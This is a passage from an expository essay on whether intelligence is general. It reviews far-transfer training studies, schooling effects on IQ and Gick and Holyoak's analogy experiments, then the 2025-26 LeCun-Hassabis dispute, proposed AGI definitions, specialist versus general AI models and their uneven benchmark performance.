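Many smaller studies had reported benefits, and this seems to be largely because their control groups did nothing new. If one class learns chess while another has only its usual lessons, the chess class also gets a new activity, extra attention and a reason to expect improvement. An active control group gets those things too, for instance by learning draughts.

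Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of chess, music and working-memory training and found smaller effects in the better-designed ones. An effect of 0.34 standard deviations would lift an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, and an effect of 0.12 to about the 55th.

| Training for children | Far transfer in the combined studies | With active control groups |
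|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34, from 5,221 pupils | Few studies, which suggest none |
| Working memory | 0.12 | Close to zero |
| Music | About 0.2 in the weaker studies | Close to zero |

The figures for music come from a larger analysis, *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020), which covers 54 studies and 6,984 children. Working-memory training did produce near transfer, with an effect of 0.46 on other memory tasks. Gobet and Sala's later review, *Cognitive Training*, reports that far transfer is also close to zero for video games. It treats chess as the exception only because few chess studies have active controls. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* does have them. In its main experiment, with 233 pupils, those who had 25 hours of chess did no better at mathematical problems than those who had learned draughts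 or had ordinary lessons.

One review, *Training Willpower*, is more positive. It covers 16 meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of other studies, on training for attention, working memory and self-control. Ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. Part of the difference comes from its definition of far transfer, which includes improvement on an untrained test of self-control as well as improvement at arithmetic. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, which reviews such training for athletes, relies on a 2019 meta-analysis of meta-analyses by Sala and colleagues, who estimated the average far-transfer effect at zero after allowing for placebo effects and unpublished failures.

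These results count against a strong version of mutualism, the theory that mental abilities help one another grow, but they don't rule out a weaker one. In the earlier example of mutualism, each of ten abilities gains 0.06 units from every unit of each of the others. Raising one ability by 0.46 standard deviations would eventually raise each of the others by only about 0.05, and a single trial would need about 5,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. Links too weak for the training studies to detect could therefore still produce a general factor.

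### What a year of school does

Schooling is the main reason to think that training can have broad effects. People who stay at school longer get higher scores on intelligence tests, but people with higher scores also tend to stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. All the studies they used had some way of separating the effect of schooling from this tendency.

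| What the studies compared | People | IQ points gained per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar early test scores and different amounts of education | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| People with more or less schooling because of a change in the law | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| Children born just before or just after the cut-off date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

A good example of the second kind is a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different places. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how researchers used the army's tests of more than 100,000 young men to estimate a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

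The estimates differ greatly in the conclusions they can support. The largest comes from children of about ten, and nobody had checked whether the gain lasted until adulthood. That gain was also larger on tests of things schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points). Gains from changes in the law showed no sign of fading, even in people tested at around age 70.

Even the smallest estimate may be too high. Early tests are imperfect, so of two children with the same score, the one who later goes to university was probably already somewhat more able. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* finds a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for this. By contrast, *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*, which uses genetic differences linked to years of schooling, estimates an effect of about 2.4 points a year.

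Schooling very probably raises test scores, including scores on tests of reasoning, which no school teaches as a subject. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that pupils may learn useful strategies for reasoning and remembering, and that school may exercise these abilities more than most alternatives do. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether g, the general factor, also rises, because most of the studies they analysed reported scores on separate tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. More education was associated with better results on particular tests, and a rise in g didn't explain the pattern.

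That result is compatible with Thorndike and Woodworth. A school year contains hundreds of hours of reading, calculating, following instructions and handling unfamiliar symbols, and most mental tests require several of these. Brain training offers a few hours of much narrower practice. A broad improvement can be the sum of many specific ones, though one study of older Scots isn't enough to show that schooling does nothing more.

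### The general and the tumour

Training studies look for transfer that happens without anyone pointing out a connection. Such transfer requires both noticing that old knowledge is relevant and being able to use it, and Gick and Holyoak (1980) separated these requirements in *Analogical Problem Solving*. They gave students a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

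Some students had first read about a general attacking a fortress. The roads to it were mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but a small group could pass. The general sent small groups down different roads, and they all reached it at the same time. When the researchers suggested that the story might help, 76 per cent of these students solved the tumour puzzle, compared with 8 per cent of those who had read no story.

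In another experiment students memorised the story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test. The researchers then told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of those solved the puzzle. Of the 15 who got no such advice, three solved it, two of them only partially. Both groups remembered the story equally well. Twelve of the 15 said it had never occurred to them to use the stories.

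The groups were small, and more students succeeded without a hint (35 to 41 per cent) when they had read only the one story. The pattern has held up, however. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise such experiments as finding that about 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 per cent after reading a story from a distant subject, and a further 50 per cent after a hint.

The experiments are therefore evidence for human generality as well as against it. Most students could apply an idea from warfare to medicine within minutes, which is far transfer, but without a hint they usually didn't notice that the idea was relevant. In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak had people compare two stories with the same solution, which made them more likely to notice the connection. People who work with a teacher or colleagues also get hints that participants in a training study don't.

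### A general learner with local skills

A mind could be general because each skill it learns improves the others, or because it can learn many different skills. The evidence that people are general in the first sense is weak, but they clearly are in the second, since the same person can learn to drive, read music, speak Portuguese and do accounts. None of the training studies contradicts this, because they test how learning one skill affects performance on other tasks, not how many skills a person can learn.

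Much of the dispute over definitions depends on whether generality means transfer from one skill to another or the ability to learn many skills. Chollet's measure emphasises acquiring new skills efficiently, so it gives people credit for being able to learn both chess and mathematics, even if learning chess does nothing for their mathematics. It would also give credit if learning one subject made the next one quicker to learn, a possibility that Thorndike and Woodworth left open. Most training studies don't measure this effect, so the case against far transfer is stronger for performance on other tasks than for how quickly people learn them.

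Narrow skills can still add up to considerable breadth. The more someone knows, the more of it might apply to a new task, as when Faloon used his knowledge of running times to memorise digits. This is close to Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument that flexibility comes from knowledge. That argument has a limit, because Gick and Holyoak's students had the knowledge they needed but mostly didn't think to use it.

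## Is human intelligence general? The dispute of 2025 and 2026

People can learn many skills, even though practising one does little to improve the others. In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether this makes human intelligence general. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was then leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist. Hassabis was the head of Google DeepMind.

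### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our impression that it is general is "simply an illusion".

His main example was chess. A good player has to look many moves ahead, and people search too slowly and remember too little to do this well, so machines beat them easily. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. For example, computers have done calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

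LeCun had already called "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer for the same reason in a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. The psychologist Steven Pinker had also called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, though he exempted the general factor in test scores.

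Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and that brains are extremely general. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it is learning, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. But he wrote that, in theory, such a system could learn anything computable, "in the Turing Machine sense", given enough time, memory and data. He thought both human brains and large AI models come close to this. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

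The chess example is weak because losing to a machine shows that people reach a low level at one task, not that they can do few tasks. Someone who plays chess, cooks and keeps accounts, each less well than the best specialist, still has considerable breadth. Hassabis's examples also have a weakness. No single person could design and build a 747. It took thousands of people who had specialised in different things and could read what others had written, so the aircraft is better evidence of what humanity can do than of what one brain can do.

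### Three senses of "general"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different properties:

- **Universal competence** is doing well in every computable environment.
- **Learning in principle** is the ability to learn anything computable, given unlimited time, memory and data.
- **Learning in practice** is the ability to learn a wide range of tasks with the time and memory that a system really has.

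LeCun and Hassabis agree that nobody has universal competence. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that no system can solve every problem. Hassabis complained of confusion because he had not claimed that one could.

Hassabis appealed to learning in principle, and he is partly right. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and endless patience can carry out any computer program one step at a time. But LeCun often points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. The processor in that gadget could also run any program if it had enough memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

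Unlike the gadget, which needs someone to write its programs, people can often work out for themselves what to do. But even unlimited time and memory don't guarantee that they will succeed. For any learner that a computer can run, we can describe a series of zeros and ones in which each digit is the opposite of the learner's prediction. A program can produce this series by running the learner and reversing its answers, so the series is computable, yet the learner gets every digit wrong however long it watches. If brains work like computers, as Hassabis thinks, there is such a series for each of us. His claim is therefore false if "learning" means finding the rule from examples, but true if learning includes following instructions from someone who already knows the rule.

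Learning in practice is closest to what people normally mean by "general", and humans are far better at it than any other animal. It is a matter of degree, and comparing two systems requires specifying which tasks count and how long each system has to learn them.

In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they confused anything, and argue that people are not competent at everything and cannot learn everything computable. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its time, memory and attention are limited, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They write that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

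### Counting functions

The claim about a tiny sliver relies on counting possible functions. Ten on-off switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings. A yes-or-no function gives an answer for every setting, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. That is about 10³⁰⁸, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

LeCun has for years used a version of this argument with much larger numbers. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each is either active or inactive, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no functions of their combined state, and the brain's visual system could compute hardly any of them.

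The arithmetic is correct, but very little about people follows from it. Hardly any of these functions can be described much more briefly than by listing all 1,024 answers, and the rest have almost no pattern to learn. A person or machine that has seen 1,000 of the answers to one of them can only guess the other 24.

A person can handle any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions by writing its answers on a few sheets of paper and looking them up. No person or machine could do this for a million fibres, because the list would have far more entries than the universe has atoms.

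LeCun makes a related point in his conversation with Manyika, saying that by any measure of complexity almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple. He takes this as another reason why intelligence has to be specialised. But a system that could learn everything with a pattern would be specialised only in that it could not learn things without one, and it would be far more general than people are.

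A more useful test is whether people fail to learn things that do have a pattern. LeCun offers a thought experiment in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would arrive far apart. LeCun expects the child would never see properly, because cells in the visual cortex mainly connect to others nearby.

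The scrambled image would still have plenty of structure. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that a computer could recover the layout of scrambled pictures from the way pairs of pixels varied together. If LeCun is right about the child, the visual system can't learn to solve a problem that a fairly simple program can. That failure would support his view much better than the number of functions does.

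It still doesn't settle whether people are general in the practical sense, because they can often get round the limits of their senses. Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation as an ability that other animals have and people can't match at a high level. Some blind people learn to find obstacles by clicking their tongues, though not nearly as well as a bat, and engineers have built sonar.

### Seven failed definitions

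Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is badly conceived. They sort definitions of AGI by whether the AI must be able to do tasks immediately or to learn them, and by which tasks count. These may be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important tasks people can do.

They then set three criteria for a useful definition. It must be feasible, so that a system could meet it at least in theory; consistent, so that a definition presented as general really is general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They list seven definitions and find that each fails. They credit one of the seven to Morris and colleagues, though it repeats OpenAI's wording, and the table leaves it out.

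| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human thinking isn't general |
| Hassabis: does nearly any cognitive task people can | Inconsistent | Leaves out physical tasks and everything people can't do |
| Chollet: acquires skills efficiently | Inconsistent | He calls people general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues: performs a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Infeasible | Resources are finite |
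| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Infeasible | Covers every computable environment |
| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not assessable | Needs an ever-growing set of tests |

The claims of inconsistency depend on reading "general" as "covering everything", but people rarely use the word that way. A general hospital, for example, treats most illnesses and isn't expected to provide services unrelated to health. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that wording matters when it describes the goal of a whole field, because the belief that people are general has led researchers to try to imitate them. That is a fair concern about researchers' goals, but it doesn't make a definition such as Hendrycks and colleagues' contradictory, since the definition could be renamed "human-level AI" without any other change.

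Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, even one that doesn't do well in every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues' verdict wrongly treats doing well everywhere as a requirement. They also argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. They assume that the tasks have to be learned separately, which isn't true of the sums in Yudkowsky's parable about addition.

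### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI system could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills.

They think the most promising route is self-supervised learning, where a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, combined with models of the world that let it plan. They are sceptical of language models that write one word at a time, because they think errors build up. If a model gets one word in a hundred wrong and can never recover, its chance of writing 1,000 words without a mistake is about 0.004 per cent. But a model can detect and correct a mistake, and language models now write long proofs that pass a computer's checks.

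It is reasonable to apply the criteria to SAI itself. Taken literally, its definition is not feasible, since nobody can exceed a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Changing the wording to "match or exceed" would fix that. A harder problem is that Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against definitions that cover everything. Wolpert's theorem is about learning, so it applies to a system that adapts at least as much as to one that already performs. The theorem doesn't rule out SAI because SAI covers only useful tasks, not because it replaces performance with adaptation.

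SAI is consistent, because it isn't defined as general. But a system that could learn every human job and many others would be more general in practice than any person. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* noticed the same oddity in LeCun's forecasts. LeCun denies that there is any such thing as AGI, yet expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most definitions would count as AGI. He more or less concedes this to Manyika when he says that he disagrees only with the word "general".

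SAI does worst on assessability. Suppose system A learns to design proteins in one day and to fold laundry in a hundred days, while system B needs ten days for each task.

| Way of comparing | A | B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, equal weights | 50.5 days | 10 days | B |
| Average time, 95 per cent of the weight on proteins | 5.95 days | 10 days | A |
| Average speed, equal weights | 0.505 tasks a day | 0.1 tasks a day | A |

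The ranking depends on how useful each task is, but Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not "precisely defined utility". They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, and call the choice largely separate from their argument. But the choice can't be separate if it determines which system is more intelligent. They criticise OpenAI's definition for needing an endless list of tests, but anyone who measures speed of learning also has to choose what the system should learn.

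The measure also ignores what a system knew beforehand. A system with a stored solution to a task "learns" it at once and gets the best possible result, although Chollet's formula would give it no credit. Goldfeder and colleagues describe their definition as most similar to Chollet's, but they leave out the part that accounts for prior knowledge. The advantage is that speed is far easier to measure than built-in knowledge.

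Speed of learning is still worth testing, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing it. GPT-6 Astra's results on it suggest that the language models Goldfeder and colleagues doubted are doing rather well, if speed of adaptation is the right measure.

### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

Also in February 2026, *Nature* published nearly the opposite argument. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does.

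Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence requires breadth across many domains, with enough depth in each. It doesn't have to be perfect, competent at every possible task, similar to a human mind in how it works, or better than everyone. They point out that no individual meets a stricter standard. Marie Curie, for example, won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry but was no expert in number theory.

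They then argue that language models meet the standard we apply to each other. In a 2025 version of the Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Models had also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems and answered doctoral-level exam questions. We wouldn't hesitate to call a person who did all this intelligent.

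Chollet's objection to inferring general ability from a machine's skill at chess also applies to Chen and colleagues' argument, but it is much weaker there because their evidence covers hundreds of different skills rather than one.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language isn't enough. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Chen and colleagues don't think a body is necessary, since a person who can barely move may be highly intelligent. This seems right about the meaning of "intelligent", though it means their claim covers only part of what people can learn to do.

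Hassabis rejected the conclusion for a different reason. At Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He thought that AI still needed continual learning, good long-term memory, the ability to learn from a few examples, and better reasoning and planning.

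Chen and colleagues compare AI with one person, whereas Hassabis compares it with the whole species. An AI could easily meet the first standard and fail the second, as every human being does. Some of the gaps Hassabis listed have also narrowed since January. Results on ARC-AGI-3, for example, suggest that AI has become better at learning from few examples. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, takes a position between the two. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience.

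### Whether specialists win

Specialised machines might be better to build even if people aren't specialised in LeCun's sense. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either task. They see no conflict with Sutton's bitter lesson, because a system can specialise in proteins even if its designers know little about them.

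Their case rests on limited resources, and its strength depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of a hundred tasks needs one unit of its own training, plus the same 50 units of background, such as language and arithmetic. A single system needs 150 units to learn them all, while a hundred separate specialists need 5,100. If the tasks had nothing in common and each needed 51 units, the single system would also need 5,100. It would need even more if learning one task interfered with another, which Goldfeder and colleagues note can happen.

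#### Protein structure

Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 competition, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. AlphaFold's designers built a great deal into it, including a way of comparing the protein with its evolutionary relatives. General models have not caught up. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's recent work on proteins, the company's general models are weak at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

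#### The mathematics olympiads

In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and fell one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get nine hours in all.

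In 2025 a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems. Both were language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit.

This is good evidence that specialists don't always win, but the comparison is imperfect. The problems differed between the two years, and DeepMind had given Gemini extra training on mathematical proofs. Specialists had also improved, and Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, solved five of the 2025 problems too.

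#### Protein design

The newest test comes from designing proteins to do particular jobs. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model trained specially for this kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

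In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to one of five targets. Of 322 designs, 35 attached, and the number of successes per target ranged from 1 to 18. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the overall success rate of about 11 per cent with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. In a second experiment, the models wrote new sequences for parts of antibodies, and 128 of 182 attached to their target.

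| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that attach to a target, in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Building a protein around a fixed part, on a computer | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a given overall fold, on a computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein, on a computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

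The laboratory figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams chose different targets and selected their designs differently. The computer tests are comparable, but as oaoage notes, the models may have memorised some of the answers in training. Only the unreleased model beat RFdiffusion at building around a fixed part, where GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

Specialised programs also helped with the first laboratory experiment, supplying the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and choosing which candidates to test. So the 35 successes came from a combination of general and specialised systems, and we can't tell how many GPT-6.2 would have achieved alone.

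When a general model can use specialised systems, it matters less which kind performs better. A general model that can run AlphaFold can predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold can, with some extra computation. DENDRAL had already combined general methods with specialists in much the same way.

The claim that specialists win is hard to test. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a general system won't match a specialist unless it recovers specialisation internally, for example by sending different kinds of question to different parts of the network. If a general model wins, they can say that it must have specialised internally. Some language models use only part of the network at a time, but the parts needn't correspond to subjects. When researchers at Mistral examined one of their models in 2024, they found no obvious division by topic.

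### Uneven competence

General models are also far more uneven than we would expect a person with the same achievements to be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, contains 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

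The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four similar ones, and on average the five models were consistently right in only 85.8 per cent of families. Random errors would explain most of that drop, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four in a row right about 89 per cent of the time. The models also got at least one question right in every family, so they seem to be unreliable rather than completely lacking in any of these abilities.

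Seventy-three per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with recent computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, and call the pattern a "jagged frontier". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick similarly describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI".

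The frontier looks jagged partly because we rank tasks by how hard people find them. Reading a neon sign takes enormous computation, but evolution has given us the machinery for it. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally, though it takes very little computation. If we ranked tasks by the computation they require, people would look jagged instead. This is Moravec's paradox again. On this point, LeCun is right that we tend to mistake our own profile of abilities for the natural one.

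General models also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares them on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average. Hong and colleagues suggest that models do better on ordinary benchmarks because developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks, because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because real work also requires a model to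 find out for itself what it needs to know.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on this work. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

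Epoch is one small organisation that does an unusual kind of work, so these scores don't show how models would do in a law firm or a hospital. But they show why unevenness matters more in a job than in a test. A test score averages strong and weak answers, but excellent calculations don't make up for a wrong main finding in a research report.
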